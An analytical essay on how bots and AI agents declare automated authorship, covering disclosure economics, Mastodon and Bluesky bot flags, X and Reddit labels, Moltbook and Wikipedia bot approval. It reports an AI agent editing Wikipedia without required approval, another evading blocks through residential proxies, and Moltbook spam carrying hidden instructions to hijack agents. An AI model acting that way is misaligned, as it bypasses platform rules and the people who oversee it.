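# Self-declaration of automated authorship: bot flags, robots.txt, provenance metadata and AI disclosure

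## Self-declaration: terms and incentives

A self-declaration is a statement by an automated system, or by whoever runs it, that an account, a request or a work is automated. Examples include the word "bot" in a Telegram account's name, a program's use of its own name when it requests a page from a web server, and a record in an image file of the generator that made it. Online services rely on such statements because usually only the party running the machine knows for certain whether a machine did the work.

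The operator is the person or organisation that runs an automated system and decides whether it declares itself. The declaration often passes through a relay, which is a server, platform or tool that hands content on and may keep, change or drop the declaration. A reader is a person or program that receives the declaration and may act on it. Undeclared automation is automated activity that carries no self-declaration, and spoofing is declaring a false identity.

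Self-declaration is hard to require on an open protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging data between programs that anyone can use without a gatekeeper's permission. The Internet Society (2016) describes the internet as open in this sense, since anyone who keeps to the existing standards can set up a new service "without asking permission". This openness also means that nobody can make honesty about automation a condition of entry. A platform that controls its own accounts can, though many have not. *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022) compared the rules of nine platforms as they stood in 2020 and 2021. Only Telegram, Wikipedia, Viber and Discord had an explicit mechanism for telling automated accounts from human ones. Twitter wanted developers to reveal that an account was automated but gave them no clearly defined way to do it.

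A declaration is useful only if it is true when the operator makes it, it survives in transit, and the reader acts on it. Each condition can fail on its own. An honest flag doesn't help the reader if a relay strips it out, or if it arrives intact in software that never displays it.

### When declaring pays

Truth at the source depends largely on what the operator stands to gain. Let B be what being known as automated earns the operator, and C what it costs. Let q be the chance that somebody detects an undeclared system, and F the penalty that follows. Declaring pays B − C. Hiding pays −qF. The operator therefore declares when B − C is greater than −qF, or

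B + qF > C.

The benefit of self-declaration can be mundane. For example, Makhortykh and colleagues note that Telegram does not require a phone number when a developer creates an automated account. The main drawback is that some people think less of automated work and some filter it out.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, build the same trade-off into an economic model of a content platform. A creator uses AI to make a work of quality v. If the creator discloses this, viewers credit only a fraction f of v. If the creator conceals it, the platform's detector catches the work with probability β. Viewers then apply both the discount f and a further trust discount k, and the platform adds a penalty p. Production costs and the platform's commission weigh on both choices alike and cancel out, so that disclosure wins when

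β[(1 − fk)v + p] > (1 − f)v.

This condition is qF > C with B set to zero. β is the chance of detection, the square bracket is the full penalty, and the right-hand side is the creator's loss from the audience's discount. With the paper's illustrative values of β = 0.6 and k = 0.8, and no penalty from the platform, a creator discloses only if viewers will still credit about 77% of the work's quality. A penalty worth a fifth of v lowers that threshold to about 54%.

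In the model, the platform sets the penalty for hiding AI use to maximize its own profit. This penalty is high when AI content has little value, moderate when it has middling value, and zero once it is good enough to crowd out human work. So the platform, the only party that can punish hiding, may lose its incentive to do so just as automation gets good. The result depends on some convenient assumptions (the detector is equally accurate on human and AI work, and a wrongly flagged human can appeal for free), but its direction is plausible enough.

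The chance of detection also varies widely between kinds of bot. *The Labeler as Mechanism Design* (2026) sets out the payoffs on the social network Bluesky. It was written by Astral, an AI agent that posts there as astral100 and declares itself as an agent. The essay supposes that a detector watching timing, content and engagement catches more than 90% of bots that post on a schedule, 70% of those that farm engagement, and perhaps 10% of those that hold conversations. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate how the penalty needed to make declaring worthwhile rises as detection becomes less likely. If B is zero and C is 1, that penalty is about 1.1 for the scheduled bot, 1.4 for the engagement farmer and 10 for the conversational agent. The penalty in the scheme Astral describes is an advisory label that lapses after seven days.

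A much harsher penalty would also fall on people whom the detector mistakes for bots. Astral would rather raise B by giving declared agents a badge and a place in curated feeds, and their operators a better reputation. This is sensible up to a point, but the reward goes to whoever makes the declaration. When the reward is tied to a particular identity, others have a reason to impersonate it. A scraper may call itself Googlebot, Google's search crawler, to get the access that websites grant to Google. The impersonator gains B minus the expected penalty for lying, which is zero where nobody checks names.

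Something similar happened with web privacy under the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). Websites summarised their cookie practices in short machine-readable tokens, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer allowed, rejected or modified their cookies accordingly. A site could therefore get its cookies accepted by sending the right tokens, even if they misdescribed what it did. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) studied how websites misused the tokens. Its abstract, quoted in the law firm Hogan Lovells' note *Carnegie Mellon study claims thousands of web sites misrepresent privacy settings*, reports errors on 11,176 of 33,139 sites, or about one in three. Some of these were syntax errors, so the figure does not show how many sites lied.

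### The evil bit

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is an April Fools' joke that takes self-declaration to its limit. Steven Bellovin of AT&T Labs published it on 1 April 2003 as RFC 3514, in the document series that also carries the internet's technical standards. It uses the one unused bit in the header of an internet packet to declare intent. The bit is 0 if the packet has no evil intent and 1 if it is part of an attack. Attack programs must set the bit to 1, and firewalls must drop every inbound packet whose bit is 1 and must not drop any packet whose bit is 0.

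In the condition above, B is zero and C is the entire value of the attack, because a marked packet never arrives. The rule that protects unmarked packets also reduces qF to zero, so the condition becomes 0 > C, which no attacker will meet. The security section jokes that if faulty components fail to set the bit, "firewalls will not be able to do their jobs properly". Bellovin also makes fun of relays. A router that splits a marked packet into fragments that are not dangerous by themselves must clear the bit, which must be set again on reassembly. Devices that rewrite addresses should mark packets as evil merely because they have modified them.

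The *AI Content Disclosure Header*, an expired proposal at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, seriously suggests a similar kind of self-declaration. It describes a field, AI-Disclosure, in which a web server would state whether and how far AI had generated a page. As with the evil bit, the sender fills in the field. But most publishers who use AI are not attacking anyone, and they would lose only some of their readers' regard by disclosing their use of AI, so for them B + qF might well exceed C.

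### What silence gives away

Bellovin's firewall has to treat an unmarked packet as harmless. Two economists had argued in 1981 that a rational reader would instead take silence as a sign that the silent party has something to hide.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A single seller offers closed boxes that hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may state the number, state a minimum or say nothing, but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have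 said "at least three". Every seller with any apples therefore reveals how many there are. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the sellers with the most apples disclose first, then those with the next most, until only sellers with empty boxes stay silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version of the result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In every equilibrium where the buyer weighs the salesman's report rather than deciding in advance to ignore it, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase, because the buyer reads the report with "extreme skepticism" and counts anything missing against the product.

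Both proofs require declarations that somebody can verify. Grossman's example of a claim no third party could verify is a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A claim the seller will not guarantee is worth no more than silence. Milgrom goes further and assumes the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

They also need readers who are sceptical of silence, and readers tend not to be sceptical enough. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers judged silence too leniently unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

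The unravelling argument is also awkward to apply to automation, because it predicts that those with good news will disclose first. Where readers prefer people to machines, the good news is that a person wrote the text. Humans would therefore have to start by proving that they are human, until readers presumed that everyone else was a bot. With a bot flag, the disclosure comes instead from those with the bad news.

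Unravelling has more scope among the bots themselves, because the operator of a harmless bot has a reason to distinguish it from harmful ones, and a reader could verify a declaration that names the operator. But humans also leave their accounts unlabelled, since they have nothing to declare, so a reader cannot tell whether an unlabelled account belongs to a person or to an operator who is withholding something. Milgrom's model excludes this case by letting the buyer detect concealment.

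Some designers of disclosure schemes object on principle to treating non-disclosure as suspicious. Astral's proposal for AI agents, *Toward a Voluntary Disclosure Spec*, holds that a missing disclosure record is not evidence of deception and does not by itself justify a negative label. This is fair to humans and to operators with innocent reasons for not disclosing, but it also removes the only pressure to disclose that unravelling could create.

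### What a missing label means

*The Disclosure Paradox* (Astral, 2026) argues that honest labels do harm. Operators acting in good faith declare their agents, while spam rings and state influence campaigns do not. As honest operators comply better, readers learn to trust the labels and begin to assume that unlabelled accounts are human, which helps dishonest operators hide.

An invented example can test this. Of 1,000 accounts on a network, 200 are bots, and 40 of those are harmful. For simplicity, all 800 human accounts are harmless. If 118 of the harmless bots declare themselves, 882 accounts remain unlabeled. The last column shows the extreme case in which all 160 harmless bots declare themselves.

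| Chance that an unlabelled account is... | Nobody declares | 118 declare | All 160 harmless bots declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| automated | 200/1,000 = 20% | 82/882 = 9.3% | 40/840 = 4.8% |
| harmful | 40/1,000 = 4% | 40/882 = 4.5% | 40/840 = 4.8% |
| harmful, if it is automated | 40/200 = 20% | 40/82 = 49% | 40/40 = 100% |

Astral is right that labels make unlabelled accounts look human, and about nine in ten of them are. If a label raises the odds that an account is automated, a missing label must lower them, and here it cuts them by more than half, so Astral is wrong to call a missing label "meaningless". But a reader would also be wrong to infer that an unlabelled account is probably safer than before because it is probably human. The risk of harm has risen slightly, because declaring removed 118 harmless accounts from the unlabelled pool and no harmful ones. The last column shows that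 the risk cannot rise much further.

The bottom row is evidence against the paradox. Astral argues that disclosure makes hostile bots marginally harder to deal with, and that behavioural detection has to remain the main defence. The second claim is right, but the labels make the detector's findings more useful to moderators with limited time. When posting patterns show that an unlabelled account is automated, there is now a 49% chance that it is harmful, up from 20% before any bots were labelled.

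These figures assume that relays preserve every label. If a relay lost half of the 118 labels, 141 of 941 unlabelled accounts would be automated (15%), and the chance that a detected automated account was harmful would fall back to 28%. The figures also assume that no harmful bot declares itself, which is fair only while declaring brings little benefit. If readers took the badge as a sign of good character, spammers would benefit from it too.

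Whether the paradox matters in practice depends on how readers interpret a missing label, and the evidence so far comes from posts and images, not accounts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news claims, some beside AI-generated images and some beside human-made ones. Labels on the AI images reduced belief in the accompanying false claims, but participants became more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images. Research on fact-checking warnings has found a similar "implied truth effect", in which unmarked items gain credibility because others carry a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. However, Wu and colleagues cite work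 by Sietsema and others (2023) in which labels for news did not make unlabelled misinformation more credible. Still, participants in the image survey made the inference that the arithmetic rules out, treating the absence of an AI label as evidence for the claim beside the image, although the label concerns how the image was made.

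## Bot flags on Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon is free software for running a social network similar to Twitter. Anyone can install it on their own server, and the servers exchange accounts and posts through a shared protocol called ActivityPub. This exchange is called federation, and the resulting network, the fediverse, also includes servers running many other programs. No company controls the fediverse, so nobody can force all bot operators to label their accounts. Mastodon instead gives each account a bot flag, a machine-readable field that the operator can choose to set.

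### How Mastodon's flag works

To flag a Mastodon account as a bot, its operator ticks "This is an automated account" in the profile settings and saves. Mastodon then marks the account "Automated". Fedi.Tips' user guide *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* describes ticking the box as the polite thing to do for any account that no human monitors.

Behind the box is a change of type. In ActivityPub every account is an "actor", and its server describes it to other servers in JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields. An ordinary account has the type Person. Ticking the box changes the type to Service. The description of an invented bot that posts tide tables might begin like this, with the address shortened:

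```json
{
  "id": "mastodon.example/users/tidebot",
  "type": "Service",
  "preferredUsername": "tidebot",
  "name": "Harbour Tides",
  "summary": "Posts high and low water twice a day."
}
```

According to Mastodon's documentation, a receiving server assumes that an actor is a Person and treats the actor types Service and Application as bot flags. In the online discussion of *FEP-2677*, a proposal for a common fediverse convention, a developer quoted the one line of code that performs this check.

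Mastodon marks bots using the actor type that ActivityPub programs already send. Many fediverse programs also have an Application actor that represents the server itself and fetches other servers' cryptographic keys, and Mastodon's code counts this actor as a bot too. This does little harm, since the server is a machine. Mastodon's default type, Person, matters more because it doesn't distinguish a human's account from a bot whose operator never opened the settings page or left the bot box unchecked.

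Developers can also set the wrong value. *So you want to make a fediverse bot?* (Rundle, 2023) advised people writing their own software to give the actor a type of "bot" or "Application". Of the two, Mastodon's documentation lists only "Application". Going by that documentation, Mastodon would not recognise the type "bot", even though the developer had declared the account honestly.

### Boosts, bridges and screenshots

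The flag belongs to the account, and the posts carry no flag of their own. A post by the tide bot is a separate piece of JSON:

```json
{
  "type": "Note",
  "attributedTo": "mastodon.example/users/tidebot",
  "content": "High water 06:40, 4.1 m"
}
```

Mastodon uses an incoming post's text, date, audience, attachments and content warning, among other properties, but none of them indicates whether the post was automated. To find out whether a bot wrote it, the server has to follow "attributedTo" to the author's profile and check the profile's type.

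The flag therefore applies to everything the account posts. Fedi.Tips notes that a bot's maintainer sometimes posts by hand from the bot's account, and the flag mislabels those posts. If a person lets a language model write every third post, flagging the account would mislabel the other two. The flag also has no history, so if the operator unticks the box, old posts lose their declaration too once other servers refresh the profile.

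A boost, which shares someone else's post with one's own followers, leaves the flag intact. It travels as an "Announce" message that identifies the booster and the original post, and the receiving server still attributes the post to the tide bot, whose type is still Service. A follower who sees the post because a human boosted it, without having visited the bot's profile, will learn that it is automated only if the app displays the author's flag beside it. If the human instead copies the text into a new post, that post's author has the type Person and the bot declaration is lost.

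The type is part of the protocol, so it travels with the post to servers that run different software. The developers of that software decide whether users see it. Rundle wrote in 2023 that Mastodon and "some other" fediverse platforms let an account identify itself as a bot. On the remaining platforms, an operator who wants to disclose that an account is automated has to say so in its name or biography, or change the code.

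The bot flag is more likely to be lost when an account is bridged to another protocol. Bridgy Fed connects the fediverse to Bluesky, which uses the AT Protocol. According to its technical documentation, the bridge converts what it receives into a common internal format and then into the destination's format. A library named granary does the converting, and only fields that it has code to convert are carried over. Version 10.0 of granary, from February 2026, converted a fediverse account into a Bluesky profile with a display name, a description, an avatar, a banner, a pinned post and a website. It did not output the actor's type, so the flag was lost.

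At the time Bluesky had no bot label of its own to convert the flag into. It introduced one in March 2026, and in a status update that June, Bridgy Fed (2026) listed "Label automated accounts as bots" among its recent changes. The changelog for granary 11.0, released on 2 July 2026, records that the library now converts Application and Service actors to Bluesky's bot label and back. The bridge now preserves the flag in both directions because volunteers and developers noticed the gap and wrote the code, and any other bridge would need the same work.

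A screenshot of a post removes all the machine-readable data, including the account's type and the link to the author's profile. The bot declaration survives only if the app displayed it next to the post and the person who took the screenshot didn't crop it out.

The Hachyderm server gets around much of this by putting a declaration in the text. Its *Bot and Post Automation* rules require almost every bot on the server to include the hashtag #hachybots in all its posts, so that users can filter them out. A hashtag survives boosting and copying, and usually screenshots. It can also survive a bridge that shortens a long post for Bluesky, because granary, since version 10.0, has moved any hashtag lost in the shortening into a separate field for tags, where software can still find it. But #hachybots is a local custom, so readers on other servers have to know it exists before they can filter it.

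### Declared bots on fifty servers

The best count of declared bots in the fediverse comes from Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*. They randomly sampled 25 Mastodon servers with more users than average and 25 with fewer, and collected 219,577 public posts by 44,840 accounts between 1 March and 21 June 2023. Mastodon's programming interface shows, for each post, whether the author's account has the bot flag, so the researchers could count declared bots directly.

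The researchers found 3,371 declared bots. These made up 7.5% of accounts but wrote 42,566 posts, or 19.38% of all posts. Declared bots averaged about 12.6 posts each, compared with 4.3 for other accounts. On one server, cryptodon.chat, declared bots wrote 45.65% of the posts.

All 50 servers had posts by declared bots, although 13 of them disallowed bots in their published rules. The bot posts on those 13 servers did not necessarily break the rules, because a server's rules apply only to accounts registered on it. The researchers took the posts from each server's public timeline, which by default also includes posts from other servers, so a bot post on a server that bans bots may have come from an account on a server that allows them.

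Zia and colleagues treat the finding as a reason to build automated moderation tools, but an administrator would hardly need one for these posts, since the flag already identifies them. A detector is needed for bots that don't declare themselves. The researchers note that Mastodon has such bots, so 19.38% is a minimum for automated posting on these servers in 2023. That figure also predates most of the AI agents now posting there.

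The researchers used the flags to train a bot detector. Each server fine-tuned a small language model on 128 of its own posts, some from flagged accounts and some not. The models averaged 0.69 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the bot and non-bot classes equally. When similar servers also shared what their models had learned, but not the labelled posts, the average rose to 0.73.

Honest declarations provide ready-made training data here, but the method counts every undeclared bot as human in both training and scoring. The model learns to find accounts that resemble declared bots, and its score drops whenever it correctly identifies an undeclared one. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would catch operators who are trying to hide.

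### What servers do with a declared bot

Each server sets its own policy, so the consequences of declaring a bot vary. Rundle advised operators in 2023 to identify a bot as a bot because administrators would otherwise be more likely to ban it.

The Mastodon server Hachyderm requires all bots to be verified and to tick the bot box. They may post at most five times a day unless the administrators agree to more. They may reply only to posts that tag them, and may not respond to keywords or hashtags. Bots that benefit the community, for example by improving accessibility, get more latitude, and approved ones may omit the required hashtag if the account is clearly marked. Administrators may limit or ban a bot that breaks the rules on behaviour. The rules sensibly go well beyond declaration, because a flag doesn't stop a bot from pestering people.

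Mastodon.social excludes some declared bots. *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account* describes one case first-hand. Its author, Andy, is an AI agent, a system built on a language model that takes actions with little step-by-step direction. Andy's account had the bot flag set, but the server suspended it in March 2026, stating that "mastodon.social does not host generative AI accounts". One of the posts cited was the one in which Andy had told another user that it kept memory files and had an operator.

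Andy had signed up on about a dozen servers in all. It could post without trouble on toot.wales, but a CAPTCHA stopped it at the confirmation page on three others. Andy claimed that most servers allow agents, but there is little evidence for this, because toot.wales is the only server where it confirmed that it could post.

An AI agent that declares itself on mastodon.social loses its whole account (this loss is C in the condition B + qF > C). An agent that didn't declare itself might have lasted longer there. The server is entitled to have such a rule, but it will probably enforce it first against the agents that are easiest to find.

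The rule also depends on distinguishing between kinds of bots, which the flag doesn't do. A tide bot and a conversational agent both have the type Service, so an administrator who wants to allow the first but not the second has to read their posts to tell them apart.

### Bluesky's self-label

Bluesky added its bot label in version 1.119 of its app, in March 2026. The newsletter Bluesky Directory (2026) reported that automated accounts could now label themselves and that the label would appear on both their profiles and their posts. Labelling posts helps people who see a bot's post in a feed and never visit its profile.

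Bluesky's bot flag is a label stored in the account's profile. AT Protocol's *Labels* describes a label as metadata about an account or a piece of content, with a source, a subject and a short value. Labels are usually free-standing objects, but the owner of a record can also write one into the record itself, which makes it a self-label. AT Protocol's *Build an Agent*, the official tutorial, supplies a short function that adds the self-label "bot" to the account's profile record. The operator needs to run it only once. The tutorial recommends this "as a best practice" and mentions no penalty for leaving it out.

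The tutorial's sample agent is a fortune teller called The Oracle, which uses a language model to answer people who mention it. The model has instructions never to break character. Putting the bot label in the account rather than in the conversation has the advantage that the label does not depend on what the model writes, so a reader can learn that The Oracle is a bot without asking it.

It is less clear what readers can do with the label. Under Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* rules, a label on an account can hide everything the account posts, while a label on a profile affects only the profile record and never hides content. Yet Astral, the AI agent discussed in the previous section, writes that users can filter accounts by the new label. If the rule for profile labels applies to bot labels, users need software that checks the profile for the label and then filters the account's posts.

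A single word also leaves out who runs the bot and what it does. penny.hailey.at, in *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, proposes a fuller record. The author, Penny, is itself an AI agent, and built on a record that another agent, Kira, had already published about itself. Each agent would keep one disclosure record at a fixed place in its account, where any program could look it up. Three fields are mandatory:

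- a statement that the account is an AI
- the identity of the person or organisation responsible for it
- a list of what it can do, such as posting, replying or following.

The record should also give the underlying model, the agent's purpose and limitations, and its level of autonomy. An agent is "supervised" if a human approves each action, "semi-autonomous" if it acts alone within set limits, and "autonomous" if humans rarely intervene. Penny's sample record describes a semi-autonomous agent that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude and cannot send direct messages.

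Penny concedes that the proposal relies on honest reporting, and argues that the aim is to let trustworthy agents distinguish themselves. The operator field is the most useful part for that purpose, because it gives people somebody to complain to. But as proposed, an agent could name anyone as its operator. The AT Protocol can prove that the agent's account published the record, but not that the supposed operator agreed to it. Mastodon solves a similar problem when a user moves to a new account, by accepting the move only if the new account lists the old one as an alias. An operator's account could confirm its agents in the same way.

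### Who labels on Bluesky

Most of the early evidence on adoption comes from Astral, which runs on Claude and carries the bot label. This evidence needs careful handling because Astral is developing a rival tool that labels accounts by their behaviour, and acknowledges a direct interest in arguing that self-labelling isn't enough.

In a May 2026 essay, Astral reported that about 59% of the agents it had tracked used the label, but did not state how many agents it tracked or how it found them. An agent that passes for human is unlikely to be on such a list, so the true share is probably lower. Nobody appears to have published an independent count for Bluesky comparable to the one Zia and colleagues made for Mastodon.

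The same essay describes three cases that the label handles badly. In the first, a group of unlabelled accounts posed as ordinary people, including a nurse and a divorced father, chatted with one another about hiking and work shifts, and promoted AI-generated books sold on Amazon. In the second, a labelled bot posted formulaic critiques of artists' work every two minutes, while its website sold digital collectibles. In the third, an account about workers' cooperatives was identified as a bot in its biography but lacked the label, so filtering software would miss it.

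The labelled art critic contradicts the previous section's assumption that no harmful bot declares itself. Fedi.Tips tells Mastodon users that "Automated" is "the sign of a good bot", which would mislead them here. The cooperatives bot is the easiest of the three to fix, since its operator had already chosen to disclose and may not have known about the label.

In an essay published in April, Astral describes how a Bluesky user, surfdude29, asked several undeclared bots to label themselves, and gives the outcome for three. One added the label within hours. The second was still sending about 142 replies a day without one, and the third continued to post under an invented persona with more than 5,000 followers. Three hand-picked cases cannot give a compliance rate, although Astral insists that "this isn't a sample size problem".

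An account's full history on the AT Protocol is public and anyone can download it, so surfdude29 was able to identify these bots from the timing of their activity. In the account that replied 142 times a day, 58% of 3,265 posts followed the same sequence of a like, a follow and a reply, all within one second. The account with the invented persona tended to post six to ten seconds past the minute, which fits a scheduled task that starts on the minute and waits for a language model to finish writing.

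The timing of the first account's posts alone strongly suggested it was automated, even though 95% of them were replies. This suggests that q, the chance of detection, is sometimes much higher for conversational bots than the 10% Astral had guessed, at least until operators learn to add random delays. At the time of the essay, Bluesky had not acted against either account, so the penalty, F, was zero. Astral proposes penalizing automated accounts that don't label themselves by reducing their reach or flagging them publicly.

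Astral also argues that the system punishes openness. Its example is Amebo, a clearly labelled bot that answered questions about a conference for AT Protocol developers. Bluesky suspended Amebo overnight on its first day. Its creator appealed, received no reply and set up a backup account, and Bluesky later restored the original. Bluesky gave no explanation, so the label may not have been the reason. A new account that suddenly answers many strangers can look like spam with or without a label. The episode does show that labelling a bot doesn't protect it from suspension.

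### X and Reddit

A company that controls its own platform has options that Mastodon's developers lack. In 2022, Twitter (now X) launched an opt-in label for automated accounts, but did not audit its use at launch. According to X's *About automated account labels*, an operator who turns on the label also connects the bot to a human-run account, which the label shows to readers. Penny's proposal lacks this two-sided link.

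X is less clear about whether the label is compulsory. The help page says that X's automation rules require it, but X's *Automation rules*, as updated in April 2026, do not explicitly do so. They focus on behaviour, and forbid running a bot that uses AI to write replies without X's prior written approval. Guidance in X's *Developer Agreement* tells developers to state in the bot's biography that it is a bot and who operates it, and to link it to a human-managed account.

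X now labels one class of bot itself instead of leaving the decision to the operator. These are bot accounts that developers create through X's programming interface. According to X's documentation, such an account has no password and nobody can log in to it. It carries the label "Automated by @owner", which points to the X account that owns the developer's app. The label is accurate because X created the account as a bot. However, these bots can only be given permission to read posts and send direct messages, not to publish posts. Bots that post in public still depend on the older label, as do bots that operate X's website through a script. X forbids such scripting and may permanently suspend accounts for it, but it has to detect them first.

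On 25 March 2026, Reddit announced its own labelling scheme for automated accounts. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a post by Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, headlined "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Accounts that use automation in permitted ways would carry an [App] label, which developers get by registering their bots. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) adds that Reddit already labelled content from apps built on its developer platform, and that the labels would appear on account profiles from 31 March.

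Registration gives operators of useful bots a reason to declare them. Foundation, a marketing agency, soon advised its clients to audit every account that posted on their behalf and to register legitimate automation before a June deadline. Fear of removal seems to have prompted this advice when an appeal to good manners would not have.

Reddit also addresses accounts that carry no label. *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the company may require certain users to prove that a human is behind the account, without asking who that human is. Unravelling would need every human to offer such proof, but Reddit requires it only of selected accounts. This spares other users the effort, but the company has to work out whom to ask. On Mastodon, thousands of separate administrators would have to agree on such a test or accept one another's results.

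Neither company has control beyond its own site. A Reddit bot's comment loses its label in a screenshot posted to another network as easily as a Mastodon post does.

### Humans posing as agents on Moltbook

On the platforms above, an account without a label is assumed to be human, but Moltbook reverses this default. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes it as a Reddit-like site that launched in late January 2026 for AI agents only. The agents post through an API, and humans mostly watch. Having an account there amounts to declaring oneself automated, so a human who posts by hand is spoofing.

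Humans had a motive to post as agents, because a post in which an agent seemed to develop a will of its own could attract a lot of attention. Some observers took the site as a sign that AI agents were about to "lift off". Humans could also post as any agent because Moltbook had left its backend exposed, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). The paper reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. It also cites a study of the site's first three days, which concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" whether a human or an AI had written a given post.

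People could get in through the exposed backend, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that they also got past the site's check for agents and ran large spam campaigns, some of which carried hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them. Spammers therefore had good reason to claim to be automated, because the claim gave them access to agents that might obey the instructions.

These findings don't show what share of Moltbook's posts came from humans. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) offers some evidence that machines wrote much of it. The busiest account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 426 a day, and 13.1% of authors were active every day of that period. But the researchers did not verify that all the accounts were non-human, and they limit their conclusions to text that looks like an agent's.

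Even a perfect check would not show how much of a genuine agent's posting its operator controls. *When Agents Talk* explains that operators write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some operators probably dictate nearly everything, while others leave the agent considerable freedom. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of Moltbook's users, raised the matter with operators and also asked each agent what instructions, feedback and material its human supplied and what it decided for itself. A bot flag cannot record these differences, so an agent that recites its operator's sales pitch and one that chooses its own topics would both truthfully declare themselves automated.

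## Bot approval on Wikipedia and AI credit lines in code

Wikipedia and most open-source software projects take contributions from strangers, but other people review them. Declaring automated authorship therefore has consequences there that it seldom has on a social network. A reviewer who learns that a machine made a change may let it through, check it more closely or reject it.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

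Operators set the bot flag themselves on Mastodon and Bluesky, but on the English Wikipedia they have to apply for it. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, describes a bot as a program that makes changes without further human decisions. The operator first creates a separate account for the bot. The account's name should make it obvious that the edits are automated, usually by ending in "Bot", and its user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. The operator stays responsible for everything the bot does and has to repair any damage.

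The operator then files a public request with a precise description of the task, how often and how fast the bot will run, and links to discussions in which other editors supported the task. The Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with technical skills and experience of the site, typically allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and a bureaucrat, an editor with the power to grant special rights, adds the bot flag. The approval covers only that task, so the operator of a bot approved to repair broken links would usually need to file a new request before the bot started sorting articles into categories.

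The flag relaxes some of the software's technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default view of "recent changes", the running list of edits across the site. Under the policy, bots without the flag should edit more slowly, because their edits appear in the watchlists of people who follow particular pages. The benefit B in the condition B + qF > C is therefore substantial for an operator with thousands of edits to make. The penalty F includes a block, which any administrator may impose on an unapproved bot without discussion, and possible sanctions against the operator. The policy exempts a small number of test edits on test pages, and bots that edit only their operator's own user pages.

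Hiding a declared bot's edits means that fewer people check them. That would be reckless if operators could set the flag themselves, because vandals would use it to hide their edits. Wikipedia can take this risk because the Bot Approvals Group has already watched the bot at work and can revoke its approval. Headbomb, an editor quoted in the policy, compares approval to a driving licence, which doesn't permit the holder to drive dangerously.

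### AI agents that did not apply

Wikipedia's procedure suits programs with narrow, repetitive jobs. Under the policy, operators should not let unsupervised bots make changes that depend on context, including even spelling corrections. An agent that writes articles would have struggled to win approval under this policy. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a guideline adopted that March bars text generated by language models from both new and existing articles. The earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, but an operator who honestly applied to run an article-writing agent would now be asking to do something the guideline forbids.

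The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that edited Wikipedia without applying for bot approval. The account TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026 and created several articles on AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March. The account then replied that it was an agent built on Claude and added a notice to its user page that an AI agent operated it. One editor silenced the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, and another blocked the account. According to ForkLog, the account was blocked under the rule against unregistered bots. In a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the agent admitted that it "hadn't filed for approval" and called the block fair, but objected to the questioning that followed.

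The agent declared itself only after people had become suspicious, so the case is weak evidence that agents will do so unprompted. The declaration did help readers, who learned which model they were dealing with and therefore which string to try. A second attempt with the string failed some days later. One editor searched the agent's public code and found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

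TomWikiAssist also volunteered the full name of its supposed operator. Wikipedia requires a bot's page to identify the operator's account but forbids revealing an editor's real identity. Nobody could be sure that the name was correct or that the person named had agreed to the disclosure. Penny's proposed disclosure record for Bluesky has the same weakness.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It made no declaration, ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which disguise a program's traffic as that of a home internet user. An editor quoted by ForkLog called it fortunate that TomWikiAssist had operated openly, when others have an interest in hiding. But administrators blocked both accounts, so TomWikiAssist gained nothing from its openness here.

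Some editors doubted whether the old rules covered such agents. The policy's definition depends on the absence of human decisions, so it fits an agent that picks its own articles and edits them without approval. Detection is the harder problem, because an ordinary unapproved bot can be spotted by its speed and volume, whereas an agent can edit at a human pace, which lowers q. As one form of detection, Wikipedia's visual editor has since September 2026 warned people who paste in text that still contains a chatbot's metadata, which is in effect a declaration the user never meant to make.

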